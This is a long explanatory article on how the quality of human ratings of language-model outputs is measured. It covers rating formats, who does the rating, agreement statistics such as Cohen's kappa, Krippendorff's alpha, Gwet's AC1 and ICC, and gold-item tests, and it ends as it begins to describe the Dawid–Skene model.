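# Evaluating the people who rate language models: how the quality of human annotation is measured

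## How people rate language-model outputs, and what makes a rating good

In human annotation of language-model outputs, people judge the text produced by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These people are called raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. A rater receives an item, which may be one answer or a pair of answers, and gives it a label, which may be a choice, a number or a set of marks. Developers use the labels to train models and to decide which of two models is better. Researchers also use them to test the automatic evaluators that now do much of this judging. It is hard to establish whether the labels are right, because most items have no answer key and the nearest substitute is usually another rater's label.

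### Four ways to rate an answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The usual single dose is 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the child should get at most 300 milligrams. Answer A is friendly, well organised and thorough, but gives the dose as 600 milligrams. Answer B is terse and gives the right dose.

In a preference comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. If answer A has a better tone and seems more complete, but only answer B gives the correct drug dose, a rater who knows the dose or looks it up picks B, while one who reads for tone and completeness picks A. The label records only the choice, so nobody who later works with the data can tell from it why the rater made that choice.

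Raters give a numerical score to one answer at a time, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. They have to decide how much one wrong number should lower the score of an otherwise good answer. Two raters may both notice the 600 milligrams in answer A, yet one may give it an 85 and the other a 10. Machine translation researchers have worked with such scores for decades, and *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) lists their drawbacks: they are subjective, vary a lot between raters, and don't show what was wrong.

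The marking of errors supplies that information. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the dominant scheme in machine translation, a trained rater highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity. A common formula then turns the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Answer A has one major error and scores −5. An answer with the right dose and five clumsy phrases would get the same score. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the formula also penalizes length, since a text that scores −10 for two major errors would score −20 if it were written out twice, although its quality is the same. Their own method drops the error categories. The rater marks major and minor errors, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with those marks visible.

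Even people have difficulty finding translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from the 2025 round of WMT, the annual machine translation contest, in which human raters scored 47% on F1 and the best automatic evaluators scored 9 to 13%. F1 combines the share of a rater's marks that are correct with the share of all errors that the rater found.

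A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance, usually with weights, and the rater decides whether the answer meets each one. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist might write four criteria: the dose is no more than 300 milligrams (weight 5), the answer gives the minimum interval between doses (3), it warns that other medicines may also contain paracetamol (3), and it is easy to read (1). Answer A meets all but the first and gets 7 points out of 12. If B omits only the warning, it gets 9. If the pharmacist had given the dose a weight of 2, A would have won by 7 points to 6. The person who sets the weights therefore makes the hard decision, rather than the person who reads the answer. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts can also write negative criteria, with weights down to −10, so that a dangerous statement lowers the score.

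In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested three leading models on five difficult cases, using 184 weighted criteria written by clinicians. The answers met every criterion of style and 80 to 90% of the criteria with the lowest weight, but only 32 to 42% of those the clinicians had rated critical. The researchers argue that a preference comparison would probably have passed all of these answers as fluent and plausible. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not run such a comparison. The low totals are also partly a result of case selection, because the team kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. The figure for the lowest-weight criteria is based on just ten items.

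### Who does the rating

In an early example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired 40 contractors based on a screening test for its work on InstructGPT, a model that learned from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the model followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

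The workforce has since grown, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI now has thousands of contractors who help to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how one such group works. A reviewer reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers to it. The rating therefore depends on the reviewer's guess about what the user intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses crowdworkers, who find work through an online platform and are paid by the task. They choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from the models. Developers may engage raters through one or more intermediary companies.

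Developers and researchers hire experts for specialised subjects. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) relied on fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Two set the scope, seven wrote the criteria, three audited the medical evidence, and two handled adjudication, which means settling disagreements between raters by discussion or by another person's decision.

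Ordinary users also rate outputs. On LMArena, a website now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In published research, much of the rating is done by whoever is available. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used its first author and three unpaid volunteers as the human raters who checked the automatic evaluators.

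### Where the labels go

A label on the paracetamol pair can serve to train a model. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer and expresses the prediction as a number. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers got higher numbers. The usual formula behind a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the two numbers r(A) and r(B) to the raters' choices:

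probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If three quarters of the raters choose A, the formula puts A ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whatever their reasons. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that resemble A, so the raters' mistake about one dose slightly influences its answers to questions that no rater has seen.

People also use labels to rank models. Arena (2026), whose public leaderboard is based on users' votes, reported in June that it had gathered more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. Companies also rank their own models this way. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, an earlier model over a hundred times its size. Some of those raters had also supplied the training data, so the team brought in others who had not, and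 the new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it doesn't rule out a preference that both groups shared, such as one for answers that sound complete.

The third and newer use of human labels is to check LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare models' outputs in place of a person. Researchers often skip this check. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. LLM judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of the 2025 papers. Human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43% by 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people.

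*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. One expert labelled 320 responses to test an LLM judge, and a second person labelled 100 of those to test the expert. The two people agreed 77.5% of the time. When labelling what happened to the chatbot's original claim, the judge agreed with the expert about as well as the second person did (0.52 against 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). This is a fair reason to use the judge in place of a person on this question, but it gives no reason to think any of the three was right.

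High agreement can also mislead when the errors that matter are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of language models to check BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Human judges consider a small share of the pairs faulty. The panel agreed with held-out human judges on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a group of five other people did (93.4%), but it caught only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the five people caught 44%. When nearly all the items are fine, an evaluator that approves nearly everything will have high agreement with almost anyone. In a set of medical answers that are otherwise sound, a high agreement figure can hide the evaluator's failure to catch a wrong dose.

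### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated judgments of the same item give the same result. The repetition may come from one rater on two occasions or from two raters on one occasion. Classical test theory, the branch of statistics that grew up around school and psychological tests, treats an observed score X as the sum of a "true score" T and a random error E:

X = T + E, and reliability = variance of T / variance of X

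The ratio runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain none. The name "true score" is misleading. T is the average score that many repeated measurements would give, so it includes any mistake that every rater makes, and such a mistake does not lower the ratio.

Validity is how far a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure. If ten people without medical training judge which answer in the paracetamol pair is more helpful, all ten may choose A, and ten more would probably do the same. Despite this perfect agreement, they would all be wrong about what matters to the child. Neither a majority vote nor an average over a larger crowd fixes this, because averaging shrinks only E.

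In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement statistics, James (2026) warns against reading too much into agreement. Oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, which push raters to judge the surface of an answer, where they agree most easily. Low agreement may come from an item that is truly ambiguous.

Still, a rating cannot be valid without some reliability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. At most one of those scores can be right, and perhaps none is, since a greeting offers hardly anything to judge. This is an extreme example among 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They argue more generally that researchers should ask whether labels measure a preference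 at all before asking how to combine the labels of many raters.

### The regress

Someone has to know the right dose to discover that the ten raters were wrong. Suppose a pharmacist knows it, and the raters' answers are marked wrong because they differ from the pharmacist's label, which serves as the reference. The pharmacist is also a rater, so that label could be wrong too. A second pharmacist can check the first, and a third can check the second, but each check relies on another human judgment.

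Actual studies add only one or two checks on an expert's judgment. In Ismail and colleagues' study, a second clinician reviewed each rubric, and three language models graded the answers alongside the expert. When at least two of the models disagreed with the expert, the criterion went back to the clinician, and the expert's rating was final. For *PRBench*, an independent expert reviewed the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. That is decent evidence that the criteria are not one person's eccentricities, though the second expert probably shares any blind spots common to the profession.

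The choice of reference can matter a great deal, as Kocmi and colleagues' comparison of rating methods shows. They used existing MQM ratings from WMT as the gold standard, on the grounds that the raters were of very high quality. They also hired ten professionals experienced in MQM to rate the same translations again. The original raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment, and the new ones marked 0.53. Either the second group missed most of the errors or the first group marked many things that were not errors, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. Even so, the two sets of ratings put 94.9% of the pairs of translation systems in the same order. A reference may therefore be good enough to rank systems but still very doubtful as a record of the errors in any one sentence.

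James adds that researchers can no longer treat human labels as an unquestioned gold standard, now that language models match or exceed human reliability on some rating tasks. Disagreement between a person and an LLM judge used to count against the judge, but now it may need investigating.

The regress can be stopped in several places. The most common is agreement with other raters, which tests reliability but misses mistakes the raters share. Where a known answer exists, researchers can mix gold items, whose correct labels they take as settled, in with ordinary ones. The paracetamol dose could be a gold item because it is listed in a pharmacist's reference book. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* extends the idea to harder questions by tying every criterion that makes a medical claim to at least one traceable source. An outside outcome can later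 confirm or refute a rating, as when a program that a rater approved crashes. Payment rules can encourage honesty by making truthful labels pay best, even when nobody knows the answer. An auditor can also examine the procedure instead of the labels: who the raters were, what instructions and how much time they had, and who settled disagreements.

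## Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest way to check a label is to have a second person judge the same item and compare the two labels. To turn the matches into an agreement coefficient, a statistician has to estimate how many would occur by chance. The estimate can be made in several ways, so the same set of labels can score 0.29 on one coefficient and 0.91 on another.

### Correcting for luck

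Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark each one as harmful or fine.

| | Rater B: fine | Rater B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fine | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: harmful | 4 | 2 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the labels match, here 90 + 2 out of 100, or 92%. It works for any kind of label but doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is high here because nearly all the answers are fine.

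Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement Pe that two unrelated raters would reach if each kept to their own label frequencies:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Each rater says "fine" 94 times and "harmful" 6 times. Two raters labeling independently at these rates would both say "fine" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of answers and both say "harmful" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so Pe is 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

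Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, allows more than two raters, and different people may label different items as long as every item gets the same number of labels. Po is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two of three raters call an answer harmful and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all the raters' labels, squaring each label's share of the total, and adding the squares. In the earlier example, this again gives 0.94² + 0.06², and kappa is 0.29.

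Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 0.08. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200 (188 "fine" and 12 "harmful") differ. This is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.1134, so alpha is also 0.29. Alpha can be used with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered or numerical scales. When two raters label everything, it is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the raters' labels and Cohen's kappa does not. James describes the two as equivalent in this case. If all eight disagreements had gone the same way, with rater A flagging ten answers and rater B two, alpha would stay at 0.29. Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.31, so the raters would in effect score higher for having different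 habits.

The statistician Kilem Gwet has a different model of luck. In it, raters guess only on some items, and a guess is like a coin toss. When nearly all the labels are "fine", few of them can have been coin tosses, since coin tosses would have produced many more "harmful" labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term of Gwet's coefficient, AC1, for K categories, where π is the average share of labels in a category:

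Pe = (1 / (K − 1)) × the sum of π(1 − π) over all categories

AC1's chance-agreement term cannot exceed 0.5, while kappa's can come close to 1. In the example, the term is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or 0.91.

### The kappa paradox

Now suppose the raters judge a different set of 100 answers, about half of them harmful. Both say "fine" on 46 and both say "harmful" on another 46. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling 4 of them harmful. They still agree on 92%, but the agreement expected by chance is only 50%, so kappa is 0.84.

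| Coefficient | Data it suits | Assumption about chance | Few harmful answers | Half harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | any labels | none | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | two raters, unordered categories | each rater keeps to their own label frequencies | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Fleiss' kappa | several raters, equal number of labels per item | everyone shares the pooled frequencies | 0.29 | 0.84 |
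| Krippendorff's alpha | any number of raters, gaps, any scale | labels drawn from one common pool | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more raters, unordered categories | raters guess on some items only | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When one label dominates, agreement can be very high and kappa very low, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of whether chatbots use remembered preferences at the right times, two raters agreed 97.75% of the time on one question. Chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, so kappa was −0.010. The raters' few objections hardly ever fell on the same item. On another question, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0. By contrast, the raters in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), who checked whether chatbot answers broke a given rule, agreed less often (88.9%) but had a kappa of 0.76, because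 both labels were common.

Critics of kappa rightly object that it depends on the mix of items, which raters do not control, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare. If a chatbot becomes safer, kappa will fall even if the raters work as carefully as before. But a low kappa can also correctly indicate poor labels. In the first example, the two raters flagged ten different answers between them and agreed on only two. If the goal is to find harmful answers, their labels are poor, despite an AC1 of 0.91. Two raters who each flagged six answers at random would agree on about 89% of all answers. Their kappa would be 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.87.

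Another alternative, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), treats every label as equally likely by chance. With two labels it equals 2 × Po − 1, so it puts percent agreement on a different scale without adding information. It is 0.84 in both examples. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a mean PABAK of 0.853 for experts who agreed on 92.6% of labels.

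The dispute has no general solution, because the coefficients measure different things. The table of counts is the most useful thing a researcher can publish, because no single coefficient shows separately how often raters agree on each label. In the first example, the table shows that when one rater flags an answer, the other also flags it a third of the time, and that when one says "fine", the other does so 96% of the time.

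Researchers often translate coefficients into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. On that scale the same 92% agreement is fair in the first example and almost perfect in the second. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that the scale does not apply to AC1. Krippendorff is stricter, and recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

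Kappa also depends on the number of categories, and a fixed threshold can't allow for this. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, with their errors independent and spread evenly, get a kappa of 0.49 if there are two equally common labels and 0.69 if there are ten.

A coefficient also needs a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.65 for the first example and 0.73 to 0.95 for the second, although both have the same number of answers. The first interval is much wider because kappa there depends almost entirely on the ten answers that at least one rater flagged. If a single label changed so that the raters agreed on three harmful answers instead of two, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42.

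Published intervals can be nearly as wide. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged how far chatbot replies to people in distress endorsed what the user had said. Their kappa was 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement could be close to chance or fairly good.

### Scores, and the average of a panel

When raters give scores, some disagreements are worse than others. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 chatbot answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They gave the same score 56% of the time and came within one point 95% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.43. Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether the scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5.

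Weighted kappa fixes this by giving each disagreement a penalty. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two scores, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a four-point difference as 16. Kappa is 1 minus the observed total penalty divided by the total expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha can use the same squared differences. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of scored chatbot answers, used quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa rather than a coefficient for more than two raters because few of its roughly 1,000 raters had scored the same items. Alpha was designed to handle missing ratings, so it would have been at least as good a choice.

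For numerical scores, such as 0 to 100, the standard measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It has no term for lucky guesses and instead treats luck as random noise in the scores. It divides the variation in the scores into three parts: real differences between items (V_items), differences in how harsh raters are (V_raters) and everything left over (V_rest). For a single rater drawn from a larger population, the formula is

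ICC(2,1) = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest)

and for the average of k such raters it is

ICC(2,k) = V_items / (V_items + (V_raters + V_rest) / k)

James lists other versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). ICC(1) suits studies in which a different set of people scores each item. ICC(3) applies when the raters in the study are the only ones of interest. It ignores constant differences in harshness, so it does not fall when one rater always scores ten points lower than another.

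Agreement figures can be much higher for the average of a panel than for a single rater. If items account for half of the variation in individual scores, the ICC for a single rater, ICC(2,1), is 0.5, but the ICC for the average of nine such raters is 0.9. The higher figure is relevant only if the study uses the average of nine raters, and many training datasets have just one label per item.

For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers and reported an ICC(2,k) of 0.996 for their average. Individual raters were also very consistent with each other. The average correlation between pairs was 0.967, which is remarkably high for scores from 0 to 100. The answers may have been easy to tell apart, since they came from a small, old model, or the raters may not have worked entirely independently.

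Comparing an LLM judge with people's average scores can also make the judge look better than the people. *What Users Cannot See* reports a kappa of 0.40 between its two experts on endorsement, and kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 between two LLM judges and the experts' average. The paper warns that this does not mean the judges are better than the experts, because the average contains less individual noise than either expert's scores.

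The same caution applies to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. They agreed with each other 56% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with their majority vote 72% of the time. A fairer test compared each person in turn, and the judge, with the other raters. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) also compared each crowdworker with the average of the others and found an alpha of 0.320. The alpha between an LLM judge and the crowd's average was 0.583. This is good evidence that the judge predicts the crowd's ratings better than a typical crowdworker does, but it doesn't show that the judge is right, since the crowd can be wrong.

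### Agreement with oneself

A rater can also judge the same item twice. This is a fairly direct test of noise, because any difference between the labels cannot come from two people having different values. The gap between sessions must be long enough for the rater to forget the first answer, or memory will inflate the measured agreement.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, and ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. A rater could also change to "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. Raters chose the same side again for 73.9% of the 46 strong preferences and 58.6% of the 29 slight ones. The researchers cited this gap as a reason to test their models on strong preferences only. That is a sensible precaution, but with so few comparisons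 the gap could easily be chance.

Repeated ratings were more stable in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again, after a long delay and in reverse order, they gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who sorted news texts by topic a second time agreed with their own earlier labels at an alpha of about 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the language model GPT-4o.

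Models do well on this test for reasons that have little to do with judgment. One LLM judge in Tiwari's study gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with those of the nine people.

How consistently raters agree with themselves limits how often they can be expected to agree with each other. If a rater's labels on two occasions are independent draws, two raters cannot agree more often than the average of their self-agreement rates. When people match their own earlier choices about 70% of the time, and two people agree at a similar rate, their disagreements may reflect noise more than differences of opinion.

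### Agreement in preference data

Agreement rates in early work on human feedback were between 60% and 80%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose the better of two summaries. On one subset, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Using the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

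In the same project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may correct oversights, but it may also lead one person to defer to another, so agreement reached this way is not independent evidence. Leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the project's reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test did not select for higher agreement.

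*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement.

If each answer in a pair wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%. Agreement of 63% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and agreement of 73% to a kappa of 0.46.

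Part of the disagreement comes from asking raters one question about two qualities. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and they agreed on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. Narrow questions may also help explain the very high alphas in *IndoPref* (2025), a set of Indonesian chatbot answers. Between two groups of native speakers, alpha was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency.

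Agreement rates in recent datasets are close to the early ones. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (interval 0.412 to 0.444). Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, where more of the questions can be settled with facts, and 0.348 for the arts. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of preferences, and LLM judges on more than 90%.

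Figures far above this range are worth checking, because the researchers may have removed disagreeing labels before calculating them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare most pairs of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The weighted kappa of the raw labels was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also removed the pairs on which the labels cancelled out.

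Filtering of this kind raises agreement regardless of how good the raters are. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but still present. The filtered data may well be better for training, but 0.489 is the figure that describes the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter on a larger dataset and reports agreement of 0.890.

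How a study handles ties also affects its measured agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call them equal. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one rater called a tie and the other picked a side. Studies that forbid or discard ties therefore cannot be compared directly with studies that count them.

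The more raters there are, the less likely they are to all agree. The three experts who compared research reports all agreed on 57.8% of pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about 25%. Even fairly consistent raters can produce a rate that low, since five independent raters who each give an item's usual label 76% of the time would all give it on only a quarter of the items. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs, enough to show how divided people are on a particular pair, which an average rate over a whole dataset cannot show.

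### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to read 73% agreement as 73% accuracy. Suppose that each pair has one better answer, that two raters each find it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 70.6% of pairs and both wrong on 2.6%, so they agree on 73%. Fairly good raters can therefore have an agreement rate in the low seventies. By the same calculation, 63% agreement would mean each rater is right about 75% of the time.

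For the same reason, a model that predicts raters' labels can score higher than the rate at which the raters agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for such a model. But under the formula, each expert would be right about 83% of the time, and a model that was always right would match the majority vote of three experts on 92% of pairs. James also advises against using agreement as a hard ceiling.

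All of these calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently, but raters often make the same ones. Suppose that in 30 of every 100 pairs the worse answer is more polished, and each rater picks it 84% of the time. In the other 70 pairs, each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time. The raters still agree on 73% of all pairs, as before, but each picks the better answer in only 64%. Even raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree on 73% of pairs.

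Without the assumption of independence, the agreement rate only sets limits on raters' accuracy. If one answer in a pair is better, exactly one of two raters is right when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree. With 73% agreement, their average accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 13% to 87%. The upper limit is still useful because it shows that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, who agreed 63% of the time, cannot have been right more than 81.5% of the time on average, unless many of the pairs had no better answer. Researchers need other evidence, such as gold items, to find out where a group of raters falls between the limits.

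## Estimating how accurate each rater is

A researcher can measure a rater's accuracy directly by counting how often the rater gives the known answer on gold items. Some gold items make up a qualification test that applicants take before any paid work. Others are unmarked among the ordinary items, so that raters cannot make an effort only on the test.

### Tests with known answers

For *UniSumEval* (2024), a collection of rated summaries, researchers hired only crowdworkers who correctly answered all ten questions on a test that imitated the real task. Applicants also needed at least 1,000 accepted tasks on the platform and an approval rating above 95%.

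Ten questions reveal little about a rater. Suppose the items are two-way, like preference comparisons, and the pass mark is nine. A rater who is right with probability p passes with probability

10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

| True accuracy | Gets at least 9 of 10 | Gets all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 74% | 35% |
| 95% | 91% | 60% |

The test keeps out guessers, but it also turns away most raters who are right 80% of the time. With a pass mark of seven, 88% of those raters would pass, but so would 17% of guessers. A longer test separates the two groups much better. With fifty items and a pass mark of 35, 97% of the 80% raters pass and only 0.3% of guessers. A score of nine out of ten also gives only a rough estimate of a successful applicant's true accuracy, with a 95% interval from 55% to nearly 100%.

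The uncertainty grows when the researcher wants to know which mistakes a rater makes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a volunteer judged whether photographs were correctly labelled. Thirty of the photographs were controls with known answers, 15 with correct labels and 15 with wrong ones. The volunteer accepted all 15 correct labels, but also accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they reached a decision on. Some photographs were repeated, and the volunteer's answers matched on all 12 that they decided both times, so their self-agreement did not reveal the missed errors.

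Researchers can correct for such misses. If a rater flags 20% of the labels in a collection, catches 10 of every 14 wrong labels and never flags a correct one, about 28% of the labels are probably wrong. But a miss rate of 4 in 14 has a 95% interval from 8% to 58%, so the corrected figure ranges from 22% to 48%.

An attention check is an easier test that shows only whether a person is reading. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), people judged online posts about well-being, and three items in every batch of 30 told them which label to choose. The researchers discarded the labels of anyone who failed two of the three. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, required raters to pass 80% of the checks. With only three checks, this meant passing all of them, so the study dropped a rater who had passed two. It also dropped a rater who had passed the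 checks but whose average kappa with the others on one question was 0.13. This person was evidently reading the comments but judging them differently, which an attention check is not designed to detect.

Even an easy check can eliminate most raters. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed one, although the researchers had screened them, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. For *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers wrote answers that were deliberately bad in one respect, such as accuracy or style, and checked whether raters gave them a low score for it. This tests some judgment as well as attention. The researchers removed raters who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work.

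### Where gold labels come from

A gold label may come from a reference book, as with the paracetamol dose, or from an expert. *Play Favorites* collected three expert scores per gold item and accepted any score between the lowest and the highest. This is fair to raters when the experts differ, but it makes the least certain items the easiest to pass. If the experts' scores run from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, a random guess has a 60% chance of counting as accurate.

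*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes how a company can either draw gold items at random from the ordinary work or insert items it selected in advance. A random draw represents the work better, but someone must establish the right answer to each item drawn. Companies that select their own items tend to choose clear cases, and a rater's accuracy on clear cases is weak evidence of their accuracy on hard ones.

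Wrong gold labels penalize good raters. Suppose raters choose between two answers and one gold label in ten is wrong. A rater who never makes a mistake will match the gold label 90% of the time and pass the nine-out-of-ten test only 74% of the time. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the chance of passing falls from 38% to 22%. Raters who share the researcher's mistakes score higher than they should. If the researcher had marked the friendly answer with the 600 milligram dose as the better one, the test would select raters who judge by tone.

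Raters may also learn to recognize gold items. Gold sets are small, so the same few items go to many people. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding crowdworkers can use this repetition to identify the gold items. They can then answer the gold items carefully and rush the rest.

Any rule for excluding raters also lets researchers remove, deliberately or not, people whose labels spoil the result. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a good safeguard. A separate team handled exclusions and was not allowed to base them on either of the two metrics the study compared. The team excluded one person, and the paper gives the main result without that person's 14 reviews (72.4%) and with them (72.3%).

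### The Dawid–Skene model

Establishing the answer to every gold item is expensive and sometimes impossible. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without any known answers. In their case, several doctors had taken histories from the same patients, and nobody knew the patients' true condition.

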